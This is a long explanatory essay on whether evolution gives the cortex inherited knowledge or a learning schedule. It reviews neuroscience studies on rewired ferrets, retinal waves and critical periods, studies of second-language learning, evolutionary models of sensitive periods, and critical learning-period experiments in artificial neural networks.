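If evolution gave each cortical area knowledge specific to its function, the auditory cortex should process visual input poorly. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested this in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They rewired only one side of each brain and left the other side's visual pathway normal for comparison.

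Once the ferrets were grown, the researchers trained them to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light, using lights that the normal side could see. When the researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired side could see, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They had learned the rule with normal visual cortex, yet they treated signals arriving through auditory cortex as seen rather than heard.

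The rewired pathway could also distinguish striped patterns of different widths, but it needed wider stripes than the normal one. Its neurons had developed a map of the visual field and preferences for edges at particular angles. In a companion study, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that these preferences were arranged less neatly than in normal visual cortex.

This supports the idea that cortical areas share a learning algorithm and get much of their role from their inputs. The blurred vision suggests that inherited differences between areas still matter, although the surgery may also have given the cortex a poorer signal.

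The result is weaker evidence against inherited knowledge than it may seem. Auditory cortex could start with weights suited to hearing and then lose them as it learned to process vision, as can happen in transfer learning. A better test would compare how much visual experience the rewired cortex and normal visual cortex need to reach the same performance. If visual cortex inherits weights or settings that speed up visual learning, the rewired cortex should need more.

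The ferrets also received their first visual input before they could see. Ferrets open their eyes about a month after birth, and until then their retinas produce signals spontaneously.

### Training data from inside the body

Before a mammal's eyes work properly, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across the retina from each cell to its neighbours, so nearby cells fire at nearly the same time, unlike distant ones. Given this pattern, a simple learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire together can sharpen a retinotopic map without any light. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less orderly grow up with disrupted visual responses and have trouble following moving stripes.

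Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that retinal waves can help prepare the visual system to detect the direction of movement. For a short period before young mice open their eyes, the waves tend to travel across the retina in one direction, which resembles the flow of the scene past a mouse running forwards. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves, neurons that detect the direction of movement developed abnormally.

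Those neurons were in the superior colliculus, which Byrnes counts as part of the innate brainstem, so the experiment is not direct evidence that the cortex learns about motion from waves. But it does show that activity resembling experience can help wire a region that works almost as soon as the eyes open. A region that is ready when the animal needs it may therefore not have been ready when it formed.

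This activity resembles pretraining because it prepares the brain for later learning from the world. In the notation of the first section, the genome supplies part of the data, D. The genome does not need to store the resulting weights, because specifying a retina that produces waves takes far fewer instructions than listing the synapses the waves adjust.

Developers pretrain a network once and copy the weights, but every mouse has to do its own training, on waves of neural activity that evolution shaped. Byrnes's view allows for such training. But if an animal can learn from inherited data, good performance at birth doesn't rule out learning from scratch. To rule it out, researchers also have to block the activity and see whether the ability still develops.

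The brain can learn from its own spontaneous activity only those patterns that a simple process can produce. Waves of this activity can contain evidence that neighbouring points belong together, or that scenes flow past a moving animal. Nobody has found waves that form images of faces or cats, so waves are a better explanation for the cortical maps of newborn monkeys than for the visual categories of two-month-old babies.

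Some neural activity needs no sense organs. Brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, have no eyes or ears. In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in human and mouse organoids spontaneously fire in repeated sequences. Some neurons keep a rigid order, and others vary. Slices of cortex from newborn mice showed similar patterns. Cells that had been separated and regrown in a dish did not show them, which suggests that the sequences depend on how developing tissue assembles itself.

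The sequences are strong evidence that growing brain tissue organises its own activity without sensory experience. They are not evidence of knowledge, because nobody has shown that a particular sequence represents anything or would help an animal do anything. They could reflect useful starting weights, result from the architecture, or provide a framework that makes later learning easier.

### What controls a newborn's movements

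Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that a newborn's cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs, and that this control emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Until then, circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord produce the movements. In sleeping baby rats, for instance, the brainstem makes the limbs twitch, and the motor cortex responds to the feeling of the twitch without having caused it.

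If the brainstem moves a newborn's eyes, then a newborn following a face does not show that its cortex has any knowledge of faces. This challenges much of what psychologists say about young babies, because they usually infer a baby's thoughts from where it looks or turns its head. Byrnes cites the argument in support of his view. It also fits the explanation that Sugita's monkeys relied on a crude face detector in the brainstem.

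But the argument is about motor output, and a cortex that cannot yet move the body may still represent what the eyes see. O'Doherty and colleagues found categories represented in the visual cortex of babies too young to do much with them. We would expect this if, as Cusack proposes, babies build up representations before using them.

Blumberg and Adolph's argument also exposes a weakness in Byrnes's definition. If the cortex has no control over movement at birth, its outputs cannot help the animal, whatever its synapses contain. By that definition, a fully pretrained cortex that was not yet connected to the muscles would count as learning from scratch. Researchers therefore have to look at internal cortical activity as well as babies' behavior to find out whether the cortex starts with knowledge.

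### Which findings separate the views

| Finding | If evolution preset cortical knowledge | If the cortex learns from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Visual maps in newborn monkeys | Expected | Allowed, as architecture or as a result of retinal waves |
| Object categories at two months | Expected | Allowed if two months of sight are enough |
| No face patches without seeing faces | Unexpected, unless unused patches fade | Expected |
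| Auditory cortex that can learn to see | Allowed if new input can replace old weights | Expected |
| Firing sequences in organoids | Allowed | Allowed |
| Newborn movements controlled below the cortex | Allowed if the cortex is not yet connected to the muscles | Expected |

The missing face patches are the best evidence for choosing between the views. Faces are among the most important things a monkey sees, and they have looked much the same for millions of years, so if evolution installed knowledge in the cortex, we would expect it to include a face detector. The categories found in two-month-olds favour inherited features for now, but nobody has shown how much a baby can learn in its first weeks.

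None of these studies tests the meta-learning comparison, because they all measure what a brain can do at a given age rather than how quickly it improves. Arcaro and colleagues could have tested it with their deprived monkeys. If evolution tuned the cortex to learn faces quickly without giving it any knowledge of them, the monkeys should at first have been no better with faces than with equally complex new objects, but should then have needed fewer examples to learn the faces.

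## Critical periods in the brain as an evolved timetable

The same experience can rewire a young animal's cortex but leave an adult's almost unchanged. In the first section's notation, this is a difference in the schedule, s. The classic evidence comes from young animals with one eye closed.

### One closed eye

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for at least a month. In a normal cat, most neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, over 98 percent of the neurons did not respond to the eye that had been closed. The kittens saw very poorly with that eye after it was reopened.

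Disuse alone does not explain this. When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the neurons still responded to both. When they covered the eyes alternately, so that the two never worked together, nearly every neuron came to respond to only one eye. They proposed that the eyes compete for neurons, and that a closed eye loses to an open one. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, put less weight on competition. They argue that some visual pathways develop without experience, and that the cortex needs vision to build detectors for certain combinations of features.

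Age matters on either account. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* reports that kittens become sensitive to the closure of an eye near the start of their fourth week and remain highly sensitive between the sixth and eighth weeks. After the third month, closing an eye no longer has this effect.

In mice, the brain's sensitivity to closing one eye peaks at about four weeks of age. *Age-Dependent Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Mice* compares the effects of closing one eye at different ages. At 25 days old, four days of closure were enough to shift the cortex towards the open eye. At 95 days, the closure had to last longer. A week of closure had no significant effect at 130 days, and two weeks had no significant effect at 215 days. Other researchers have seen shifts in some mice as old as eight months, so the critical period may not end completely in every animal.

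### What opens and closes the window

Takao Hensch and other neuroscientists have traced the timing largely to parvalbumin cells, fast-firing neurons that inhibit their neighbours by releasing a chemical called GABA. The main steps are these:

1. At first the inhibitory cells are immature, and closing an eye does not shift the cortex.
2. Signalling molecules prompt the parvalbumin cells to mature. Gibel-Russo, Benacom and Di Nardo (2022), in *Non-Cell-Autonomous Factors Implicated in Parvalbumin Interneuron Maturation and Critical Periods*, trace these molecules to nearby neurons, to supporting cells called glia, and to tissue outside the cortex.
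3. Inhibition becomes strong enough, relative to excitation, for the window to open.
4. Perineuronal nets, a mesh of sugars and proteins, form around the parvalbumin cells. They contain molecules that hinder the remodelling of connections, and the window closes.

*Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes how benzodiazepines, sedatives that strengthen the effect of GABA, can open the window early. Mice that lack a gene called *Gad65* make too little GABA, and their window fails to open. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that benzodiazepines restore plasticity in GABA-deficient mice. This is good evidence that the window stayed shut because of weak inhibition rather than some other effect of the missing gene.

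Breaking down the perineuronal nets in adult animals makes the visual cortex plastic again. The adult cortex is therefore still capable of large changes, but the nets help prevent them.

Losing a single gene can also change when a critical period occurs. Mice without *Mecp2*, a gene that helps regulate other genes, have their critical period about ten days early, according to *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress*. Their parvalbumin cells and perineuronal nets also mature early. This shows that small genetic changes can alter the timetable, which must be possible for natural selection to tune it. It doesn't show that an earlier critical period would be better, because losing this gene is harmful.

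### Early stages first

Different brain regions have their critical periods at different ages. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* suggests that higher functions such as language may depend on the critical periods for lower functions occurring at the right times.

There is a simple reason why a layered learner might settle its early stages first. Suppose that a neuron in a higher visual area learns to detect corners by combining a neuron that prefers vertical edges with one that prefers horizontal edges. If the two edge detectors later drift to other angles, the corner detector will respond to the wrong things, although its own synapses have not changed. Everything built on the corner detector will go wrong as well. Fixing the edge detectors first avoids this, at the price of making early mistakes hard to correct. (Engineers can test the idea directly, by changing when each layer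 of an artificial network is free to learn.)

Evidence on higher functions in people comes partly from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which moved young children from Romanian institutions into foster care. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that the move did most good before 15 months for language, before 20 months for social skills at the age of eight, and before 24 months for reading, secure attachment and IQ. The cut-off for language comes before the one for reading, as the layered argument predicts. But children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so these cut-offs could partly reflect how much deprivation a child had suffered rather than the age at which a critical period ended.

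### Grammar at seventeen

Estimates of when the window for language closes range from 12 months, for the sounds of a language, to 18 years, according to *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*.

People can confuse how fast someone learns a language at a given age with how well they end up speaking it. If learning ability collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, anyone who started after age five would have too little time to master it. Final ability would therefore decline with starting age from five onward, even though a fourteen-year-old would still learn as fast as a younger child.

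Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, tried to separate the two. They wrote an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect, and it spread widely enough on social media to give them 669,498 usable participants. They then fitted a model of the form

grammar known = 1 − exp(−E × K)

where K is the learning rate added up over every year since the person first met English, and E allows for how much English different groups hear. The rate could stay constant, or fall at any age and at almost any speed. In the best fit it held steady until 17.4 years and then dropped. This model explained 89 percent of the variation in the performance curves, compared with 66 percent for a model with a constant rate. People still had to start by about 10 to 12 to reach a native level, because even native speakers went on improving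 until around 30.

Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, checked whether the sharp drop came from the formula. They added more participants, also scored the quiz with a method that accounted for each question's difficulty, and used a curve that could also fit gradual declines. Their four analyses put the drop between ages 17.9 and 18.3.

*Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022) raises a different objection, that Hartshorne and colleagues fitted one learning-rate curve to everybody. When the reanalysis treated the groups separately, a continuous decline fitted better for people who grew up with English and for those who moved early to an English-speaking country. A break appeared only among people who learned English outside such a country, at 18.6 years, and among late movers, at 19.0. The reanalysis attributes these breaks to schooling. That would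 explain why only some groups show one, since leaving school matters most to people who learn English there, whereas a biological clock should affect everyone.

This is a serious objection, but a break would also be hardest to detect in the groups that don't show one. Most native speakers missed fewer than three of the 95 questions that counted. Someone who knows nearly all the tested grammar by 17 will score about the same whether or not their learning rate then halves.

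Both sides find a decline, but neither has established its cause. Joshua Tenenbaum told MIT News that it could be biological or could come from social changes such as leaving home and starting full-time work. Flege's *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning* argues that late learners may fall short because they hear less of the language, and from less fluent speakers. The first language can also interfere. *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning* (Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik, 2022) studied 56,024 adult immigrants learning Dutch and found a larger decline with age among those whose first language was less like Dutch. A general loss of plasticity would not by itself produce that pattern.

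Second-language learners may also be the wrong people to study. Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period*, argue that starting late has largely different effects on a first language than on a second, and that acquiring a first language depends on the brain developing together with experience of language. If they are right, even a perfect curve for learners of English as a second language would reveal little about the critical period for a first language, which is the one that matters most to an infant.

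### Why a learner should become harder to change

Biologists have asked what timetable evolution should favour. They usually speak of sensitive periods, when experience has more effect than at other times, and reserve "critical period" for cases where plasticity afterwards drops to zero.

*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes an influential model by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan. In the model, an organism grows up in one of two environments, such as safe or dangerous. It doesn't know which, but it inherits an estimate of how likely each one is. At each step it can either sample a cue, which is sometimes misleading, or adapt its body a little more to one environment. The best strategy is to sample early and then commit, so experience matters most near the start of life.

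A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a young bird lives where the main food is either seeds or fruit, and inherits even odds between them. Each cue is right 75 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a cue that points to seeds changes the odds in favour of seeds as follows:

new odds = old odds × 0.75/0.25 = old odds × 3

A fruit cue divides the odds by three. The table follows a bird whose cues so far have all pointed to seeds.

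| Seed cues so far | Chance of seeds | After another seed cue | After a fruit cue | Difference the next cue makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 2 | 90% | 96.4% | 75% | 21 points |
| 3 | 96.4% | 98.8% | 90% | 9 points |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 3 points |

The fifth cue is as reliable as the first but has about a sixteenth of the effect. After two seed cues, no single cue can change which food the bird should expect.

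This bird's plasticity falls because it has become more certain, not because its genome specifies an age at which to stop learning. A bird with worse cues would stay flexible for longer. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) describes animals that fit this pattern. Zebra finches with no adult to copy can learn song until a later age than usual, and constant white noise delays the specialisation of hearing in rat pups. However, deprivation also damages brains in other ways, so a longer window may sometimes reflect damage rather than an adaptive response to poor cues.

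Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, later modelled cues whose reliability changes with age. They measured plasticity by copying simulated organisms at a given age, giving the copies opposite cues from then on, and comparing the adults. Sensitive periods late in development evolved only if cues became more reliable with age. For example, an animal's size relative to its rivals predicts its adult fighting ability better as they all approach full size. Such increases in reliability might help explain why some social learning peaks in adolescence.

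In *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (2022), Walasek and colleagues let the environment change while the organism grew. Where plasticity evolved, it never fell to zero before adulthood. The bird example shows why. If there is a 10 percent chance that the main food changes between cues, no number of seed cues can make the bird more than 86 percent sure that seeds will be the main food when the next cue arrives, so its confidence after that cue will always differ by at least 28 points depending on which cue it gets.

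Even a constant environment can favour some flexibility. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, modelled organisms that could undo their earlier specialisation. This ability often evolved because an organism that started out uncertain about its environment sometimes specialised in the wrong direction.

These models calculate the best strategy instead of simulating how natural selection would find it. They also fit some critical periods better than others. Frankenhuis and Walasek acknowledge that all the models they know of concern environments that vary between generations or individuals. Much of the visual world is the same for every member of a species, and nobody had modelled a brain system adapted to such constant features, so the classic case of the closed eye still lacks a model.

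### Cheaper or safer circuits

Windows might instead close because a stable circuit takes fewer resources to run or is less likely to break. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe fruit flies that evolved shorter lives when bred for better learning, and starving flies that stop forming long-term memories, which take a lot of energy to form. The corner detector illustrates the risk of breakage, since later circuits rely on earlier ones staying the same.

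The brain also spends energy on the nets that limit plasticity, which seems odd if the purpose of limiting it is to save energy. Frankenhuis and Walasek reply that this energy is part of what plasticity requires, because an animal that could not learn would not need the nets. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the energy-saving explanation harder to test.

The finches provide a better test. If windows closed only to save energy or protect finished circuits, a finch's should close at the usual age whether or not it had heard a tutor. The delay in finches without a tutor suggests that gathering information matters too. Walasek and colleagues' models include no penalty for plasticity, and it often declines anyway, so a penalty isn't needed to explain the decline, though real brains may well have one. Both explanations could apply if a brain stays plastic until it has learned enough, then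 locks in the result because further change would use too much energy or put finished circuits at risk.

### Inheriting a schedule

A timetable would take up very little of the genome. Recording an opening and a closing age for each of 180 cortical areas, at eight bits per age, would take 2,880 bits, or 360 bytes. This estimate excludes the molecules that carry out the instructions, but many areas can share those. The evidence from finches suggests that part of what is inherited is a condition, such as "stay open until you have heard a tutor", rather than a fixed age.

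The schedule specifies when a circuit should learn, and experience determines what it learns. This fits poorly with evolution as pretraining, in which the inheritance is a set of useful weights, and better with the other comparisons. Real and colleagues' architecture search could alter a network's learning rate as well as its layers, and a meta-learning outer loop could tune the whole schedule. In Byrnes's account, the genome also sets how fast each area of the cortex learns at each age. Critical periods are therefore evidence that evolution supplied more than stored knowledge, but they do not favour architecture search, meta-learning or Byrnes's account over the other two.

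In the biological models, an organism can still inherit knowledge, because its starting estimate is information about the world its ancestors lived in. If one environment is much more common and the cues are poor, the best strategy in Walasek and colleagues' 2022 model is to ignore experience altogether.

It is less clear that the timetable helps people learn from little data. Hubel and Wiesel's kittens show that a given experience changes a young cortex more than an older one, but the change left the kittens nearly blind in one eye. People also remain more data-efficient than machines after a critical period closes. In Hartshorne and colleagues' data, immersion learners who began learning English in their late twenties eventually outscored native speakers aged about seven. These learners had a first language to build on, but they learned from only as much English as one person can hear and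 read.

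## Whether timed learning helps artificial networks

The brain's critical periods may exist because a timetable helps animals learn, or they may be a side effect of learning that would appear in any layered network. Artificial networks can help separate these possibilities because they have no parvalbumin cells or perineuronal nets, so a critical period in one of them needs another explanation. Engineers can also add or remove a timetable and measure how learning changes.

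### Blurred pictures early in training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a childhood cataract in convolutional networks learning to classify the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. They first trained the networks on pictures that had been shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged again, which destroyed the fine detail. They later switched to clear pictures and trained for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data, so every network had as much clear training as one that had never seen a blurred picture.

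If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was much higher, up to three times the normal level. The researchers also tried a 40-epoch blur starting at different points in training. The network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, while its accuracy was still rising fast, and a late blur did little or no harm.

Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon recovered. Starting with random noise instead of pictures did lasting harm, but less than starting with blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur does more harm because it teaches a network that pictures have no fine detail, while noise teaches it nothing about pictures. Similarly, raising an animal in the dark can lengthen its critical period and do less harm than distorted vision.

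To find the cause, they used Fisher Information, which measures how much a network's predictions depend on each weight. For a small change to one weight,

change in predictions ∝ F × (change in weight)²

where F is the weight's Fisher Information. The total across all weights rose steeply early in training, then fell as accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it.

In normal training, the middle layers held most of this information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers held more of it, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the pictures became clear. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network had lost its ability to move information between layers. This resembles the problem with the corner detector in the previous section, because the later layers had already adapted to what the earlier ones supplied.

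### Two pathways in a race

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks simple enough to describe with equations, because each layer only multiplies and adds. Their network had two pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs. They temporarily stopped one pathway from learning.

Suppose that each pathway has D layers and starts with small weights of equal size. The strength K with which a pathway carries a feature then grows as follows:

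growth of K ∝ D × K^(2 − 2/D) × (what remains to be learned)

With one layer, growth does not depend on K. With more layers, the stronger pathway grows faster. For example, suppose that a feature needs a total strength of 10, both pathways start at 0.01, and one cannot learn until the other reaches 1. The rule gives these final strengths:

| Layers in each pathway | Pathway that was always open | Pathway blocked at first |
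|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

A late block has no effect because nothing is left to learn. Blocking both pathways equally would favour neither, which fits Hubel and Wiesel's finding that closing both eyes left many neurons responsive to both. The model also reproduced a result from animals in which part of the open eye's retina was damaged. The previously blocked pathway learned only the feature that the open one could not.

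*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that these critical periods come from winner-take-all competition after researchers disable half of the network, which is different from a whole network becoming harder to train. The whole network still gave the right answers because the pathway left open took over.

A second experiment by Kleinman and colleagues avoids both problems. A network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table of numbers after seeing 2,000 of them. The table was a mixture of five underlying patterns, but the network first practised on a table with ten. Long practice on the first table made the final guesses worse in networks with more than one layer. The harm disappeared when the researchers showed the network 3,000 or 4,000 numbers from the second table. Practising first on a simpler table with two patterns also did no harm. Early experience may therefore matter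 most to a learner with little data, such as a child.

### Reopening the window

Engineers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each weight change, as training goes on. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested whether this explains the lasting damage from blur. Pawlak repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, a standard network, starting the learning rate at 0.1 and reducing it by 3 percent each epoch. A network trained on degraded pictures for 100 epochs therefore starts training on clear ones at a learning rate of about 0.005.

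The early deficit again did lasting harm. But when Pawlak returned the learning rate to 0.1 at the switch to clear pictures, the network almost caught up with one that had seen only clear pictures. Restarting at a higher learning rate gave better recovery.

Achille and colleagues found a critical period even with a constant learning rate, as did Kleinman and colleagues, so a falling rate is not necessary for one. But Achille and colleagues' constant rate was only 0.001, so their control does not rule out that larger steps would have repaired the damage. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also finds that raising the learning rate can restore a network's ability to learn new features. It adds that weights tend to grow during training, which makes a step of the same size smaller relative to the weights.

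Reinforcement learning shows similar timing. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), networks controlling simulated walkers and runners lost the most plasticity very early in training, and noisy observations made the loss worse. Periodically resetting the networks eventually reduced this loss to almost nothing.

These results show that a critical period need not be an evolved adaptation, because a layered network can have one without a rule for when to stop learning. They do not show that the brain's critical periods, which particular cells and genes help to time, arose this way. Still, a higher learning rate restores plasticity to Pawlak's networks, much as breaking down perineuronal nets restores it to an adult animal's visual cortex.

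### Starting small

A timetable could also help by making early learning easier. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn language well partly because their minds are limited, an idea known as "less is more". As *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) explains it, infants' limited attention and memory force them to focus on local relationships in what they hear.

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, supported this with a small recurrent network that predicted the next word in an artificial language. The sentences could contain relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", so the network had to retain the plural number of "boys" across the clause to predict the plural verb "see". The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start.

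The network succeeded when Elman divided training into five stages. The first used 10,000 simple sentences, and each later stage replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. But children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried keeping the mix of sentences the same while letting the network's memory grow. In the first stage, he erased its memory of earlier words after every three or four words. He lengthened this interval by one word per stage until the fifth, when he stopped erasing it. The first stage took 12 epochs instead of five, but the network eventually performed just as well.

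Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit Elman found in starting with simple sentences. They trained similar networks on six versions of a language like his. For each version, they ran the training 20 times with simple sentences first and 20 times with complex sentences from the start. Each of the 240 runs lasted 26 epochs. Starting with simple sentences never gave better results, and overall it gave clearly worse ones, especially on the version most like Elman's.

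The two studies used very different settings. Elman's starting weights were between −0.001 and 0.001, and Rohde and Plaut's were between −1 and 1. With weights as small as Elman's, different words have almost the same effect on the network at first, which probably makes it hard to start learning. Rohde and Plaut also used a learning rate of 0.004, compared with Elman's 0.1. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut have also suggested that earlier studies stopped training on complex sentences too soon.

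Five of Rohde and Plaut's languages had rules of meaning as well as grammar. For instance, only people could walk something else, and the thing walked had to be a dog. The more these rules linked a noun to its relative clause, the greater the advantage of training on complex sentences from the start, because the clause then gave clues about the noun. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reported that limiting a network's memory at first was also unnecessary, and that it hindered learning in more English-like languages. They argue that networks learn simple regularities first anyway.

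Elman's result therefore shows that starting small can help a badly configured network learn, but not that language learners generally need to start small. Part of Newport's idea may still be right. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a memory limit helped transformers learn language. That limit stayed fixed throughout training, so the result supports limiting memory but not gradually expanding it.

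### Starting with poor eyesight

In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that babies benefit from their poor early eyesight, because a learner that cannot see fine detail has to combine information from across the whole image. There is some support for this in children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image are arranged, even after surgery. Perhaps this is because they missed the gradual improvement other children have. But they also spent their first months or years with hardly any useful vision, which could explain the problem equally well.

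Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with networks in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined decades of measurements of how eyesight changes from birth to age 25, then processed the training pictures so that sharpness, contrast and colour improved on the same schedule. The main network, ResNet-50, learned 565 object categories from 1.5 million pictures.

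The researchers then showed the network pictures with conflicting clues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of choices that follow the shape instead of the texture. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds 0.90, while a network trained on clear pictures scored 0.34.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures throughout | 0.34 | 63.0% |
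| Four months of development per epoch | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Two months of development per epoch | 0.83 | about 59% |

A version with one month of development per epoch reached 0.90, within the human range. The order of the pictures also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages, so that the network got the same mixture of image quality at random times, it relied less on shape. This control separates the effect of a timetable from that of more varied pictures.

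Blur accounted for little of the benefit. When only sharpness developed, shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.41. The development of contrast sensitivity brought it to 0.73, and all three together brought it to 0.85. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts mostly mark an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture.

The networks were also more accurate on damaged pictures. Under heavy noise, blur or bad weather, the version with two months per epoch was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. In one test on pictures with small changes designed to fool a network, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 percent.

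Poor early vision helps here, but it did lasting harm in Achille and colleagues' experiment. Lu and colleagues improved the pictures gradually, whereas Achille and colleagues kept the blur constant and then removed it all at once. The studies also measured different things. Achille and colleagues measured accuracy on clear pictures, and Lu and colleagues' version with two months per epoch lost about four percentage points on that measure too.

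Only the fastest schedule improved accuracy for the same number of pictures, and only by two points. On a smaller set of 280,000 pictures, it matched ordinary training. If the schedule made learning more data-efficient, it should help at least as much when data are scarce. So there is good evidence for better robustness but only weak evidence for learning from fewer pictures.

### Learning a second language late

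Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether a second language is harder for language models to learn if they start it later (*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, 2024). They trained two kinds of transformer, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on 600 million tokens each of English and either German or Finnish. Some models alternated between the languages from the start. Others made six passes through German or Finnish and then six through English.

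Models that started English late learned it as well as those that started early, or better, and starting late did no harm even after 48 passes through the first language. Once training on the first language stopped, the models lost almost all of it, whereas adult emigrants rarely forget theirs.

The researchers could produce a more human pattern by reducing plasticity after the first language. They added a penalty to the second stage of training:

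total error = error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing important weights

The penalty uses Fisher Information to estimate which weights mattered for the first language. With a suitable penalty strength (λ), the models remembered more of the first language and learned the second much less well. This shows that a single loss of plasticity can produce both effects. It is weak evidence that people lose plasticity this way, because any penalty on changing old weights should protect old knowledge and hinder new learning.

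Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical-period effects are not an inevitable result of learning. But they acknowledge that they reset the learning rate when they began training on the second language, which is standard practice. A similar change nearly removed the critical period in Pawlak's networks. The experiment would have been a stronger test if the learning rate had continued to fall or had stayed constant throughout.

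The kind of change may matter too. Much of what a model learns about sentences from German is still useful in English, so switching languages may be more like switching to a new set of labels than like switching from blurred pictures to clear ones. Scrambled labels did no lasting harm to Achille and colleagues' networks either.

Models that learn from sound give a similar result. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained a speech model on recordings of adults talking to young children, first in Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then in English for 120,000 steps. They tested whether it could tell apart English sounds such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog".

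Models that switched to English later generally did as well as or better than those that switched earlier, and the shortest periods of Japanese or French did the most harm. None did as well as a model trained on English alone. Early experience of another language was therefore a handicap, but unlike in people, the handicap did not grow when the switch came later. Koga and colleagues used only two random seeds per model and tested only the discrimination of sounds.

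As a follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, November 2026) examined the internals of a two-layer GPT-2 that learned English and then German or Finnish. German and Finnish differed more in the second layer than in the first. The study had only one run per condition and 20 test sentences per language, which is too little to show whether a language more closely related to English is easier to learn late.

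None of these studies tested a late first language, which Mayberry and Kluender consider a different problem. Testing that would require a model that first learns about the world without language.

### Lesson plans with little text

The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears, tests data efficiency more directly. If a curriculum (a planned order for the training material) raises a model's score without adding text, the model has learned more from the same small corpus.

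Curricula were the most popular approach in the first round. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 teams, about 42 percent, tried one. Most found no consistent improvement, although one team's model did well.

In *CLIMB* (2023), one of the teams trained models on ten million words and tried restricting the vocabulary early on, changing the order of the texts, and starting with the easier task of predicting a word's class. None of these consistently beat the team's model trained without a curriculum, though they brought small gains on some tests. A better architecture and better training settings helped much more.

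Curricula sometimes help. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a language model on passages containing only the 5,000 most common words, then expanded the vocabulary in steps. At first it did worse than a model trained the ordinary way, but it eventually did better. Starting with very few examples can do harm, however. When Pawlak trained a network on only 1,000 clear pictures before the full set, it ended up less accurate than one that had started with degraded pictures, unless he reset the learning rate.

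The most reliably useful timetable is gradually reducing the learning rate, which is already standard in machine learning. Some developers, including the LLM-jp-4 team, also change the mixture of texts during training. Models trained with these schedules still need trillions of tokens, so a timetable alone cannot explain why a child needs so much less data. If evolution's timetable makes a large difference, it must do something these schedules do not, or depend on other features of the brain.

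## How fast people learn tasks that evolution never met

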